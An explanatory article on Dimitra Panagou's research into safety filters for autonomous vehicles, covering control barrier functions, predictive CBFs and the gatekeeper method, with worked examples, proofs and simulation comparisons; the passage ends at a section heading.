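# Predictive control barrier functions and gatekeeper: Dimitra Panagou's work on online safety for autonomous systems

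## Safety filters for planners that cannot be verified

Predictive control barrier functions and gatekeeper are safety filters for robots, aircraft and spacecraft, developed by the group of Dimitra Panagou, a roboticist at the University of Michigan. A safety filter sits between a vehicle and its planner, the software that decides how the vehicle should move. While the vehicle is operating, the filter passes safe commands through unchanged and changes or blocks unsafe ones. Because the safety guarantee depends on the filter, the planner can be software that nobody has managed to verify, such as a neural network.

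Panagou earned her doctorate at the National Technical University of Athens in 2012 and joined Michigan in 2014. The Automotive Research Center's *Dimitra Panagou* page lists her as Professor of Robotics since 2026. On her personal page, *Dimitra Panagou*, she says she aims to solve safety- and time-critical problems "via provably correct solutions". Joseph Breeden, her co-author on predictive control barrier functions, wrote his doctoral thesis on spacecraft with her group and now works at Northrop Grumman, according to the *Joseph Breeden* page of her laboratory, DASC Lab. The main gatekeeper paper is *gatekeeper* by Agrawal, Chen and Panagou (2024). Devansh Agrawal finished his doctorate under Panagou in 2025.

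Panagou has repeatedly discussed learning in her public talks. At a Georgia Tech seminar on 31 March 2023, she presented a framework meant to combine adaptive, learning and control methods in provably correct missions for teams of vehicles. On 17 December 2024, she gave a plenary lecture at the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control, *Towards Safe and Resilient Autonomy using Synergistic Control, Estimation and Learning*. Her abstract for an event at the 2026 conference, *Safety assurance with AI in-the-loop*, concerns conformal prediction, a statistical technique that puts error bounds on a learned model's outputs. It also covers how to connect those bounds to safety-critical controllers, for example in aircraft that take off vertically.

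### Why the planner needs a filter

Reinforcement learning trains a planner by trial and error to collect reward. Sampling-based planners try out many random motions and keep a good one. Both can handle tasks that defeat hand-written rules. However, they often lack formal safety guarantees, according to *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026), a review that Panagou co-wrote. A collision penalty in the reward makes collisions rarer in training but does not rule them out afterwards.

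Testing cannot fully verify a planner, because nobody can test every situation a robot might meet (Michigan Robotics, *Safe Autonomy & Robot Safety*). Aviation shows the scale of the difficulty. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial on safety filters, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) cite the relevant standard for commercial aircraft, which treats a failure as "extremely improbable" at a probability of 10⁻⁹, about one in a billion flight hours. They also mention attempts to verify neural network controllers directly, but judge that the complexity of these systems often prevents a rigorous guarantee. As recently as August 2026, *Specification Guards for Neuro-Symbolic Autonomy* (Krasowski, 2026) described learned solutions as often lacking the robustness that safety-critical use requires.

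Some planners have a safety guarantee built in. *Planning system ensures a robot's flight path will remain collision-free* (Zewe, 2026) describes one from MIT that formally guarantees collision-free flight for a drone among unknown moving obstacles. A safety filter suits a team that already has a planner it wants to use but cannot verify.

Engineers call the general arrangement runtime assurance, and it predates the current interest in learned planners. In May 2016, an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force had begun installing in 2014, detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The unverified planner was a person, and Hobbs and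 colleagues stress that this makes no difference to the method. The assurance mechanism receives the current state and the desired command and returns a safe command as close as possible to the desired one, regardless of how the desired command was produced. The safety proof therefore gets no harder as the planner grows more complex, and a team that retrains its planner need not repeat the proof.

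Hobbs and colleagues caution that runtime assurance is meant to supplement some level of confidence in the primary controller, not replace it. They also note that every guarantee applies to a mathematical model of the vehicle. The guarantee no longer holds if the real vehicle differs enough from the model, unless the model allows for the error.

### A car and a wall

Most of the theory fits into one picture: a car driving straight at a wall. Its *state* is the list of numbers that describe it at a given moment, here the distance d to the wall and the speed v towards it. The *control input* u is what the driver or computer can choose, here the acceleration. Suppose the engine can deliver at most 3 m/s² and the brakes at most 8 m/s², so that u lies between −8 and 3. The *dynamics* are the rules by which the state changes: d shrinks at the rate v, and v changes at the rate u. For a general vehicle,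 control theorists write

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u,

where x is the state, ẋ its rate of change, f(x) the drift of the system when left alone and g(x) the effect of the input.

The *safe set* contains the states the system is allowed to be in. For the car, these are the states with d ≥ 0. A constraint function h expresses this as a single number, where h ≤ 0 means the state is safe. For the car, h = −d. This is a narrow idea of safety. *Enabling Safety for Aerial Robots* (Naveed, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), an overview from Panagou's group, also includes limited resources and adversarial attacks among the things a safe aerial robot has to cope with.

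A car 1 m from the wall and moving toward it at 10 m/s has hit nothing, so it is in the safe set. But with a maximum braking deceleration of 8 m/s², stopping from speed v takes a distance of v²/(2·8), which is 6.25 m at 10 m/s. Even with the brakes fully on, the car reaches the wall at roughly 9 m/s. A filter that waits for h to approach zero before acting would therefore act too late to prevent the collision.

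What matters is whether the car can *stay* in the safe set. An *invariant set* is a set of states that the system, under a given controller, never leaves once inside. For the car, the states with v²/16 ≤ d form such a set, provided the controller brakes fully whenever the two sides become equal. Invariance belongs to the car and its controller together: with weaker brakes, or a controller that brakes late, the set shrinks. (Hobbs and colleagues reserve the name "safe set" for the invariant set and call the larger one the constraint set, which can confuse anyone reading across the literature.)

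### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function, or CBF, turns this into a rule that a computer can apply many times a second. It is a function φ of the state, negative or zero on the set the designer wants to make invariant. For the car,

φ = v²/16 − d,

the stopping distance minus the distance available. The function φ qualifies as a CBF if, at every state where φ ≤ 0, at least one input within the vehicle's limits satisfies

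dφ/dt ≤ α(−φ).

Here α is any strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The condition limits how fast φ can rise. Far from danger, φ is very negative, α(−φ) is large, and φ may rise quickly. As φ nears zero, the permitted rate of increase falls to zero, so φ cannot become positive. In *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions*, a tutorial on the Panagou group's work, Garg, Usevitch and colleagues (2023) state the resulting theorem that a suitably continuous controller makes the set invariant if it always meets the condition.

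The filter then picks the permitted input closest to the nominal one, u_nom, which is the input the planner wanted:

minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² over the admissible inputs u, subject to dφ/dt ≤ α(−φ).

For dynamics of the form above and simple limits on u, this is a quadratic program, a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve quickly. For the car, one can solve it by hand. The rate of change of φ is v(1 + u/8). With α(s) = s, a speed of 10 m/s and a planner that commands an acceleration of 2 m/s², the condition allows up to 3 m/s² at 20 m from the wall, so the planner's command passes unchanged. At 15 m the limit is −1 m/s², so the filter brakes gently. At 10 m it brakes at 5 m/s², and at 6.25 m it brakes as hard as the car can. The condition never requires harder braking than that, which is why this φ is a valid CBF.

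In these formulas, negative values are safe. Many papers use the opposite sign and define the safe set by h ≥ 0, which changes the condition to dh/dt ≥ −α(h) but not its meaning. Kim and colleagues use the positive convention, and Garg and colleagues use both in a single paper, so comparing formulas requires checking the sign first.

### Where the ordinary CBF falls short

The condition involves only the present state and the present input. Garg and colleagues call the resulting inputs "pointwise optimal" or "myopic", because each is the smallest correction possible at that instant, chosen without regard to later consequences. In the car example, how early the car brakes depends on α. With α(s) = 4s instead of α(s) = s, the car 10 m from the wall could keep accelerating at 2 m/s², but would have to brake much harder shortly afterwards. Neither choice of α accounts for where the car is headed.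 If two cars are approaching a crossing, one could avoid the conflict by slowing slightly five seconds ahead. An ordinary CBF tends to act late and hard, or else to hold the car back long before any conflict is likely. Predictive control barrier functions are meant to address this weakness by evaluating the planned motion some way into the future.

The other difficulty is finding a valid CBF. The obvious candidate for the car, h = −d, fails because its rate of change is v, which does not contain u. Braking changes the speed first and the distance only afterwards. A standard fix, the higher-order CBF, adds a second condition that enforces the first. With the simplest choice of functions, this amounts to keeping v ≤ d (in metres and seconds). But a car at 10 m and 10 m/s is exactly on that limit, and staying within it requires braking at 10 m/s², while the brakes can deliver only 8. The optimisation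 problem therefore has no solution, although the car could stop with almost 4 m to spare. The function φ above avoids this problem only because the stopping distance of a car on a straight road has a simple formula. Most vehicles have no such formula, and Garg and colleagues list finding valid CBFs, including under input limits, among the main challenges of the field.

The problem gets worse when several constraints apply at once. If a lorry is close behind the car, one CBF may require braking at 5 m/s² or more to avoid the wall, while another permits at most 3 m/s² because of the lorry. No input satisfies both, even though each function may be valid on its own.

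### Two older remedies

Model predictive control (MPC) deals with the short-sightedness directly. At each step the computer chooses a whole sequence of future inputs, say fifty over the next five seconds, that minimises some objective while keeping the predicted motion in the safe set. The vehicle applies the first input, and the computer solves the problem again from the new state. MPC takes more computation than a CBF filter because it chooses fifty inputs at each step instead of one. For vehicles with nonlinear dynamics moving among obstacles, the problem may also have many local solutions, or the computer may find none in the time available.

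Looking ahead does not guarantee safety either. With a horizon of half a second, a car moving at 10 m/s appears safe 6 m from a wall because it will travel only 5 m in that time, but it is already too close to stop. Designers therefore usually require the predicted motion to end inside a known invariant set, so they still have to find one.

The designer can supply a backup manoeuvre known to make the vehicle safe, and a backup set in which the manoeuvre can hold it for ever, instead of searching for a formula for φ. For the car, the manoeuvre is full braking, and the backup set is standing still short of the wall. Agrawal (2025), in *Architectures for Safe Autonomy*, the slides from his doctoral defence, used the example of a lift, which people are willing to enter because a spring mechanism grips the shaft if the cable breaks. To find out whether a state is safe, the computer simulates the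 backup manoeuvre from that state and checks that the vehicle reaches the backup set without leaving the safe set. The simulation needs no stopping-distance formula and respects the input limits automatically.

Kim and colleagues review two established ways of using such simulations. A backup CBF uses the smallest safety margin along the simulated manoeuvre as its barrier function and adjusts the planner's input with a quadratic program, as before. At every update, model predictive shielding simulates the planner's command for one update interval, followed by the backup manoeuvre. If the simulated sequence is safe, the planner keeps control until the next update; otherwise, the backup takes over.

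Both approaches share a drawback, which Kim and colleagues call "safety evaluation on backup". The filter checks whether the vehicle could still carry out its backup manoeuvre, so it may block a planned motion that is safe. Suppose the road bends away just in front of the wall and the planned path follows the bend. At 10 m/s, a car within 6.25 m of the wall can no longer avoid it by braking in a straight line, so a shield that only checks braking at the next update will stop the car before it gets that close. A filter that could also check braking *after* the bend would let the car through, and gatekeeper gains much of its freedom by searching over when to switch to the backup manoeuvre.

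## Predictive control barrier functions: the proof and two simulations

A safety filter can also look ahead along the motion the planner wants to make, rather than along a backup manoeuvre. Panagou's group released two barrier functions built on this idea in April 2022. The simpler one assumes that every vehicle will keep its present velocity. Black, Jankovic and colleagues (2022), in *Future-Focused Control Barrier Functions for Autonomous Vehicle Control*, designed it for cars at a crossing without traffic lights. If ξ is one car's position relative to another and ν its relative velocity, the two will be closest after

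τ* = −(ξ·ν)/(ν·ν)

seconds. The barrier function compares their distance at that moment with the distance they must keep. This keeps cars off collision courses altogether, even while they are far apart, which is stricter than safety requires. A relaxed version therefore tolerates a predicted collision as long as the cars are still far enough from each other.

In *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Online Safety Critical Control*, Breeden and Panagou (2022) drop the assumption of constant velocity. Their function accepts any path that the vehicle's dynamics allow. Its tolerance for a predicted violation depends on how many seconds remain before the violation begins, rather than on the current distance between the vehicles. Breeden and Panagou expect time to be the better measure when distances change very fast, as they do between satellites.

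### From a predicted path to a single number

The construction starts from a nominal path, p(τ; t, x), which gives the state the vehicle would reach at a future time τ if it started from state x at time t and followed its nominal control law μ. This path may pass through an obstacle. One permissible choice of μ sets the controls to zero.

The filter computes the constraint function h along this path from now until t + T, where T is the horizon, and finds the first peak of h, at a time M*. If h is already falling, the first peak is now, so M* = t. If h rises all the way, the peak is at the end of the horizon. When h is positive at the peak, the path becomes unsafe on the way there, and R is the time at which h crosses zero. When h is zero or negative at the peak, the path is safe up to that point, and R equals M*. The predictive CBF is

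H*(t, x) = h(M*, p(M*; t, x)) − m(R − t).

Here m is a margin, in the same units as h, that is zero when no time is left and grows with the time remaining.

Suppose two cars must stay 5 m apart, and h is 5 m minus the distance between them. On their present paths, they will be closer than 5 m in 5 s and will then come within 2 m of each other, a maximum violation of 3 m. With m(λ) = λ, each second left before the violation begins offsets one metre of it, so H* = 3 − 5 = −2. If neither car does anything, the predicted violation stays at 3 m while the time left shrinks. H* then rises by 1 every second and reaches 0 when 3 s remain, so at least one car must act before then.

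The filter applies the usual CBF condition, dH*/dt ≤ α(−H*), to H*. With α(s) = s, it does not intervene until 4 s remain. At that point H* = −1 and is increasing at the maximum permitted rate, so the filter begins to adjust the cars' speeds. A steeper margin, m(λ) = 2λ, would move the deadline to 1.5 s before the violation and require a sharper correction.

While the peak lies inside the horizon, the rate of change has a simple form:

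dH*/dt = m′(R − t) + B(u − μ).

The term m′ is the slope of the margin, and B measures how strongly the present input u changes the predicted peak and the time R. Because u enters only linearly, even when the constraint is nonlinear, the filter remains a small quadratic program with u as its only unknown.

### What the theorems guarantee

Breeden and Panagou first prove that H* ≤ 0 implies h ≤ 0, so a vehicle with a non-positive H* is safe now. If h is falling along the path, the margin is zero and H* equals the present value of h. If h is rising towards a peak at or below zero, its present value is no higher than that peak. If the peak is above zero, H* can be non-positive only when the margin is positive, which means that R lies in the future and h has not yet crossed zero. A filter that keeps H* ≤ 0 at all times therefore keeps the vehicle in the safe set.

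Their main theorem is that H* is a CBF, meaning that some input satisfies the condition wherever H* ≤ 0. If the path is safe up to its first peak, the nominal input satisfies it. Otherwise, a different input can lower the predicted peak, postpone the violation or both. The theorem assumes no limit on u, so the input can make dH*/dt as negative as necessary. The original h need not be a valid CBF. For the car and the wall, h = −d is not one, but the predicted distance a few seconds from now depends on the present acceleration.

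A path that touches the boundary of the safe set without crossing it complicates the proof. The path is safe, but following it brings H* to zero in finite time, which cannot happen with the usual smooth choices of α. Breeden and Panagou therefore extend the standard invariance theorem to functions α that are infinitely steep at zero. Their sufficient condition, α(m(λ)) ≥ m′(λ), also requires a margin m whose slope is zero at λ = 0. The functions m(λ) = λ² and α(s) = 2√s satisfy this condition, but the linear margin in the example above does not.

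The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The present input must be able to affect future safety along the path. There is an exception at the peak itself: if a path leads into the middle of an obstacle, the filter may be unable to lower the peak but can still delay the violation.
- Lowering the peak and delaying the violation must not work against each other.
- The filter must know the safe set over the whole horizon, including where obstacles will be.
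- H* must vary continuously, and h must not rise arbitrarily fast along the path.
- The inputs must be unlimited.

Knowing the future safe set is realistic for a piece of debris in a known orbit, but much less so for a human driver.

Neither theorem assumes that the vehicle follows the nominal path. A learned planner could therefore propose the commands while the filter predicts with something much simpler, such as constant velocity, and the proof would still hold under the same assumptions. But Breeden and Panagou expect the filter to correct earlier and more gently than an ordinary CBF only when the predicted path resembles the one the vehicle will take.

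### Two cars at a crossing

The first simulation has one car driving straight on while another turns left across its lane. Each car has a fixed lane and a preferred speed, and a single controller sets both accelerations. Breeden and Panagou compared their filter with an exponential CBF, a form of higher-order CBF, and with nonlinear MPC using the same horizon. The exponential CBF brought both cars to a stop, and neither got through. With either the predictive CBF or MPC, the cars passed close to each other and drove on. A variant with two cars crossing at right angles gave very similar results.

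The predictive CBF needed far less computation than MPC. The 2022 paper gives average computation times on a 2.6 GHz laptop. Breeden's doctoral thesis, *Constrained Control and Online Safety Filtering for Autonomous Space Systems* (2024), gives new times on a 3.5 GHz processor.

| Method | Both cars get through | Time per step, 2022 | Time per step, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential CBF | No | 0.0034 s | 0.0011 s |
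| Predictive CBF | Yes | 0.050 s | 0.0061 s |
| Nonlinear MPC | Yes | 0.98 s | 0.40 s |

The method is thus about 20 times faster than MPC in the paper and about 65 times faster in the thesis. The exact ratio matters little because, as Breeden notes, all three programs could be made faster.

Two scenarios are weak evidence that looking ahead prevents deadlock in general. Black and colleagues tested their constant-velocity version much more widely, simulating four cars from 1,000 random starts in each of two traffic patterns. With an ordinary CBF, the cars deadlocked in 34.7% of trials when all drove straight on and in 31.1% when one turned left. With the relaxed future-focused CBF, every car got through in every trial. In the straight-on case, the average time for the last car to clear the crossing in successful trials fell from 5.67 s to 3.21 s. The unrelaxed version failed in 3.7% of the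 left-turn trials because its optimisation problem had no solution. No cars collided under any of the three controllers. The group also used the relaxed version to drive five small rovers through a laboratory crossing, with each rover computing its own commands.

### A satellite and a piece of debris

Two objects in low Earth orbit can be thousands of kilometres apart and still collide within an hour. Breeden and Panagou simulated a satellite that had to stay at least 1 km from a piece of debris, on orbits that would make the two collide if the satellite did nothing. Their nominal path was the satellite's orbit with its thrusters off.

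The predictive CBF fired the thrusters gently as soon as the collision came within the horizon, 367 s into the simulation and more than twenty minutes before the encounter. The satellite stayed very close to its original orbit. An exponential CBF also avoided the debris, but it acted much later and needed over ten times as much thrust. A small push about half an orbit ahead shifts the satellite's position at the encounter much more than a late push, which has little time to take effect.

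MPC is a poor fit for this problem. The satellite and the debris would be too close for only 0.14 s, so a controller that checks the prediction at discrete moments could miss the violation. Breeden and Panagou did not run MPC, but they estimate that it would need more than 10,000 samples to cover the same horizon, which they consider intractable.

### Limited inputs and sampled controllers

Breeden and Panagou acknowledge that the method does not guarantee a correction within the vehicle's input limits. The theorem shows that a suitable input exists, but the brakes or thrusters may be too weak to deliver it. The method also does not support sampled controllers, which compute a command and hold it until the next update. Practically all digital controllers work this way, and the proof does not cover what the vehicle does between updates.

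The 2024 thesis, which renames the method the "path predictive CBF", leaves both gaps open. An engineer can tune the margin m by hand until the commands stay within limits. A flatter margin makes corrections earlier and gentler but rules out more states. Breeden suspects that a principled choice of m exists for some systems, and suggests that machine learning might find a margin with a probabilistic guarantee. Other chapters prove safety for sampled controllers, but with different barrier functions.

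Breeden also criticises the original assumptions. Once a vehicle has passed one obstacle, the first peak can jump from the present moment to the next obstacle, and H* usually jumps with it. The 2022 proof excludes such jumps by assuming that H* is continuous. It also requires m(T) to be at least as large as the worst possible violation, so that a danger that appears at the end of the horizon starts with H* ≤ 0. Breeden points out that this is not enough, because the path may become unsafe well before the end of the horizon, where the margin is smaller. The theorem therefore suits a simple path past one obstacle better than a cluttered street. If the unsafe region resembles a long wall, the method behaves much like an ordinary CBF. The satellite did save fuel, but Breeden calls the improvement "largely coincidental" because he knows of no way to prove it.

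In *Prediction-Based Control Barrier Functions for Input-Constrained Safety Critical Systems*, Mesbah, Pourtakdoust and colleagues (2024) obtain guarantees under input limits with a different prediction. They predict how much closer to the boundary the vehicle would get while braking as hard as it can, and add that amount to the constraint function. For the car and the wall, this gives exactly the φ derived earlier, and their method computes the same quantity numerically for systems that have no such formula. They prove that a permitted input always exists if the designer supplies a controller that halts the approach in finite time, and they demonstrate the method in a simulation of aircraft stall prevention. However, the prediction follows an emergency stop instead of the planned motion, so it does not provide the early correction that H* was designed for.

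Safari and Hoagg (2026), in *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control*, still predict the motion under a plan but let the filter change the plan. A short list of numbers describes the planned inputs over the horizon. At each instant, the filter solves one convex optimisation problem, a type that computers solve reliably, to choose the present input and the adjustment to the plan. The predicted motion must stay in the safe set and end in a backup set. The filter can also shorten the remaining prediction horizon. In effect, the vehicle can always finish the plan that the filter has already certified, so the optimisation problem always has a solution within the input limits.

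Safari and Hoagg compared their filter with nonlinear MPC and two CBF-based filters in 100 simulated trials with a ground robot among dense obstacles. Their filter reached the goal most often, never violated safety and took the least computation time. *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Non-Control-Affine Systems* (2026) extends the approach to vehicles whose dynamics do not depend linearly on the input. The guarantee depends on a known backup set, which Breeden and Panagou had hoped to do without.

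### Other methods with the same name

Two other methods are called predictive control barrier functions, and neither uses H*. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, start from an MPC-based safety filter for learned controllers. The filter looks for a sequence of inputs that stays close to the learned controller's command and ends in a known safe set. If an unexpected gust pushes the system too far, no such sequence exists. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore solve a second problem that permits violations but penalises them. Their barrier function is the smallest achievable penalty. It is zero wherever the original filter works and positive elsewhere, and their controller shrinks it at every step until the original filter works again. They demonstrate this recovery in simulation, including on a nonlinear vehicle model.

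Engineers often design a CBF for a simplified model, such as one that treats a legged robot as a moving point, but the real robot follows the resulting commands imperfectly. In *Learning for Layered Safety-Critical Control with Predictive Control Barrier Functions*, Compton, Cohen and Ames (2024) simulate the full robot ahead of time to find how much extra margin the simple model needs, and prove that adding this margin keeps the robot safe. In practice, they learn the margin from huge numbers of parallel simulations with randomised physical properties, and they have tried the method on a hopping robot.

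## What has been proved about gatekeeper

With gatekeeper, the designer must supply a backup manoeuvre and a backup set. The vehicle then follows only motions already found safe in a simulation that includes its input limits. Predictive control barrier functions need no backup manoeuvre, but they do not guarantee a correction within those limits.

### One cycle

gatekeeper sits between the planner and the tracking controller, the low-level software that steers the vehicle along a given trajectory. It runs in cycles, for instance whenever new sensor data arrive. In the original version by Agrawal and colleagues, a cycle goes as follows:

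1. Take the planner's nominal trajectory for the next T_H seconds, and identify a backup set.
2. Pick a switching time T_S between 0 and T_H.
3. Simulate the vehicle from its present state. The tracking controller follows the nominal trajectory for T_S seconds, and then the backup controller takes over for T_B seconds. The result is a candidate trajectory.
4. Call the candidate valid if it stays in the known safe set for all T_S + T_B seconds and is in the backup set at the end.
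5. Commit to the valid candidate with the latest switching time. If no candidate is valid, keep the old committed trajectory.

Unlike MPC, gatekeeper searches over a single number, the switching time. Agrawal and colleagues try a fixed number of evenly spaced times, starting with the latest and stopping at the first valid one. With ten switching times, each cycle needs at most ten simulations.

The vehicle often never carries out the backup manoeuvre at the end of its committed trajectory, because as long as the plan remains safe, each cycle commits to a trajectory that switches to the backup later than the last. Running the cycle more often therefore keeps the vehicle closer to its plan.

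### A robot with ten clear metres

Suppose a robot drives at 2 m/s and can brake at 1 m/s², and the next 10 m are known to be clear. The backup manoeuvre is full braking, and the backup set consists of the stationary states in the clear area. Stopping takes 2²/2 = 2 m. If the planned trajectory keeps a steady 2 m/s, a candidate that switches to braking after T seconds covers 2T + 2 metres, so it is valid up to T = 4 s. The robot commits to driving for 4 s and then braking.

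One second later, 8 m remain, and the planner now proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s². After T seconds of this, the robot has covered 2T + T²/2 metres and needs another (2 + T)²/2 metres to stop. The sum must not exceed 8, which simplifies to

(T + 2)² ≤ 10,

or T ≤ 1.16 s. gatekeeper lets the robot accelerate for about 1.16 s and then brake. If it tries only multiples of half a second, it settles for 1 s.

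The robot brakes at that point only if it has not found a better plan by then. If the sensors had detected another 5 m of clear floor when the planner changed its plan, the condition would have been (T + 2)² ≤ 15, and the robot could have accelerated for 1.87 s. If the planner keeps proposing to accelerate and the sensors detect no more clear floor, the robot stops exactly at the end of the clear area.

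### Why a finite check is enough

Let S(t) be the true safe set at time t, B_k(t) the part of it that the robot knows about in cycle k, and C_k(t) the backup set. Let t_k be the time of the cycle and t_B = t_k + T_S + T_B the end of the simulation. A candidate p is valid if

p(t) ∈ B_k(t) for t_k ≤ t ≤ t_B, and p(t_B) ∈ C_k(t_B).

The candidate is safe until t_B because everything in B_k is truly safe. From t_B onwards, it follows the backup controller. The backup set is invariant under that controller and lies within the true safe set, so the candidate remains safe for ever, even though the simulation covers only a few seconds.

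It follows by induction that every committed trajectory is safe for all future time. The first is safe because it is valid. Suppose the trajectory committed in cycle k is also safe. In cycle k + 1, gatekeeper either commits to a new valid candidate, which is safe for the reason just given, or keeps the old trajectory, which is safe by assumption.

The last step is to show that the vehicle is on the committed trajectory. Each new candidate trajectory starts from the vehicle's current state, so switching to it involves no jump. Without disturbances, the tracking controller keeps the vehicle on any trajectory that it starts on and that its dynamics allow.

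The induction holds whichever valid candidate gatekeeper picks and however many plans it considers. In *Provably Safe Stein Variational Clarity-Aware Informative Planning*, Naveed, Sahai and colleagues (2025) use this freedom with an optimiser that proposes several trajectories at once. Their filter tries several switching times on each trajectory and commits to the safe candidate with the lowest cost.

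### What the proof assumes

In his thesis, Agrawal sets out the conditions:

- The vehicle starts with a valid committed trajectory. If the backup manoeuvre alone is valid from the starting state, it will do.
- The estimate of the safe set is correct, and later sensing never revokes it. A place may still become unsafe with time, as ground near a spreading fire does, provided the estimate allowed for this from the start.
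- In every cycle, the designer's method can find a backup set inside the true safe set, and a controller that keeps the vehicle there. The controller must also bring nearby states into the set within a fixed time, because a manoeuvre that only creeps towards the set would never complete the check.
- The model of the vehicle is right up to disturbances of bounded size, and the tracking controller has a known error bound.

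The proof uses only the first half of the second condition, that whatever counts as safe really is safe. This matters because gatekeeper does not recheck an old trajectory before keeping it. Agrawal calls the third condition the method's primary limitation, since some vehicles and environments have no suitable backup set. But the designer need not show that the vehicle can reach the backup set from everywhere, or that the way there is safe, because the simulation checks both each time. The vehicle also need not stop in the backup set, which may move with time.

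The only assumption about the planner is that it produces a trajectory of finite length. The trajectory may pass through obstacles or unexplored space, and the vehicle may be physically unable to follow it, because gatekeeper checks the simulated motion of the vehicle trying to follow the plan. A neural network can therefore supply the plan. The theorems guarantee safety but not progress. If every planned trajectory leads into a wall, the robot ends up in its backup set and stays there.

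### Wind, measurement error and deadlock

With disturbances, the vehicle strays from the simulated motion, so validity needs a margin. Let r bound the error in the vehicle's estimate of its own state when the cycle starts. The tracking error then has a part that fades, β, and a lasting part, γ, caused by disturbances such as wind and sensor noise. The vehicle always stays within

R = β(r, 0) + γ

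of its committed trajectory. Agrawal's robust version of the check requires the candidate to keep a distance R from the edge of the known safe set, and the backup set to lie at least R + r from anything unsafe. He proves that the vehicle then remains in the true safe set under every disturbance within the bounds. The 2022 version covered disturbances to the motion but not errors in the state estimate.

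Safety requires only the margin R, and the extra r prevents a deadlock. Suppose that r is 0.10 m, the fading part also starts at 0.10 m and the lasting part is 0.05 m, so that R = 0.15 m. A check that followed the shrinking error along the trajectory would let the robot stop safely about 0.05 m from the edge of the clear area. But the next cycle would start with the full uncertainty of 0.15 m again, which reaches past the edge, so every new candidate would fail and the robot would never move again.

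With the wider margin, the robot aims to stop 0.25 m from the edge. Once its error has shrunk to 0.10 m, it is at least 0.15 m from the edge, which leaves room for a new candidate to begin. In the braking example, the wider margin shortens the first drive from 4 s to just under 3.9 s. Agrawal argues for the extra margin in a remark rather than a theorem. The margin does not ensure that the planner will propose anything usable.

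### How much performance the filter costs

A safe vehicle may still do its job badly, so Agrawal and Panagou (2025), in *Online Safety under Multiple Constraints and Input Bounds using gatekeeper*, bound the loss of performance. They introduce a running cost L that is zero while the vehicle's state and input match the plan and positive otherwise. The ideal filter would choose the safe trajectory that ends in the backup set with the lowest total cost over the planning horizon, but this is usually too hard to compute while the vehicle is driving.

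A gatekeeper candidate matches the plan exactly until it switches at time t_s, so it incurs no cost before then. Its total cost is

B̄ = ∫ L dt, from t_s to t_k + T_H.

The ideal cost cannot be negative, so the candidate's cost exceeds it by at most B̄. The vehicle can compute B̄ as it drives and use it to monitor how much safety is limiting mission performance.

One of the cost functions that Agrawal and Panagou suggest is the number of seconds spent off the plan. If the robot with 10 clear metres plans 5 s ahead at a steady 2 m/s, it leaves the plan after 4 s, so the bound is one second. The true loss is zero, because a robot that stayed on the plan for more than 4 s could not stop in time. The bound compares the candidate with a trajectory that follows the whole plan, so it overstates the loss whenever the plan is unsafe.

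The 2025 version also lets the designer choose the switching time that minimises any such cost, instead of always taking the latest. If the backup manoeuvre is the best possible one from each switching point, the best candidate solves the ideal problem exactly. But finding such manoeuvres essentially requires solving the ideal problem already, because the vehicle may switch immediately, from its present state. The practical gain comes when a decent backup manoeuvre is quick to compute. Unlike the original version, the 2025 version omits disturbances and requires a plan that the vehicle can physically follow.

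### Judging the backup instead of the plan

Model predictive shielding is the special case of gatekeeper that permits only one switching time, the update interval Δt. Bastani (2019) proposed model predictive shielding for learned controllers in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, assuming known, deterministic dynamics.

A backup CBF keeps the vehicle in the set of states from which the backup manoeuvre would work if it began now. In *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021), Chen, Jankovic and colleagues explain that this construction guarantees that the filter's quadratic program has a solution. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, the input appears in the function's first derivative. In the example of the car and the wall, h = −d was ruled out because it lacks this property.

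Kim and colleagues' objection that a filter judges the backup manoeuvre rather than the plan applies to both filters. For example, the robot might again be travelling at 2 m/s, now 2 m from a lane that is 3 m wide, with the far side clear and a lorry due in 4 s. If the robot carries on, it leaves the lane after 2.5 s, which is 1.5 s before the lorry arrives. If it brakes immediately, it stops just short of the lane. If it drives on for another 0.1 s and then brakes, it stops 0.2 m inside the lane, in the path of the lorry.

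A shield that updates every 0.1 s checks only that last option, rejects it and stops the robot at the kerb. A backup CBF also makes the robot brake, because it is at the edge of the set from which braking works. gatekeeper also checks later switches to braking. If the robot drives for at least 1.5 s before braking, it clears the lane in time and stops beyond it, so gatekeeper lets it cross.

The crossing also shows why gatekeeper has to store the whole committed trajectory. After half a second, the robot is 1 m from the lane and can no longer stop before reaching it. If the planner then proposes to brake, every candidate built on the new plan ends in the lane, so gatekeeper rejects them all and the robot follows the stored trajectory to the far side.

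### The comparison theorems

Kim and colleagues turn this into a comparison of *filter-inactive sets*, the states in which a filter passes the planner's command through unchanged. All three filters use the same planner, backup controller and safe sets. For model predictive shielding (MPS), the result is

if 0 < Δt ≤ T_H, then I_MPS ⊆ I_gatekeeper.

The theorem follows because gatekeeper searches all switching times up to T_H, so if switching after Δt is valid, the search includes a valid time. The theorem applies at moments when both filters make a fresh check. A practical search must also include Δt in the times it tries. The grid that Kim and colleagues use includes it, but a coarser one might not.

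The result for backup CBFs is weaker. gatekeeper accepts a state if the backup CBF does not change the planner's command at that state or at any neighbouring state within its safe set. The plan can then run for some short time without leaving that set, and the backup manoeuvre still works afterwards. At the boundary of the set of states where the backup CBF is inactive, it may accept a command at one instant and have to correct it immediately afterwards. There may then be no valid switching time greater than zero, so Kim and colleagues do not claim that gatekeeper accepts everything a backup CBF accepts. The proof also requires the planner's command to be locally Lipschitz in the state, which rules out sudden jumps, so a planner that switches abruptly between plans may not satisfy it.

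Both theorems compare decisions made in the same state. Once two filters act differently, their vehicles enter different states, so the theorems do not prove that gatekeeper intervenes less over a whole journey. The simulations address that question.

### Three simulations

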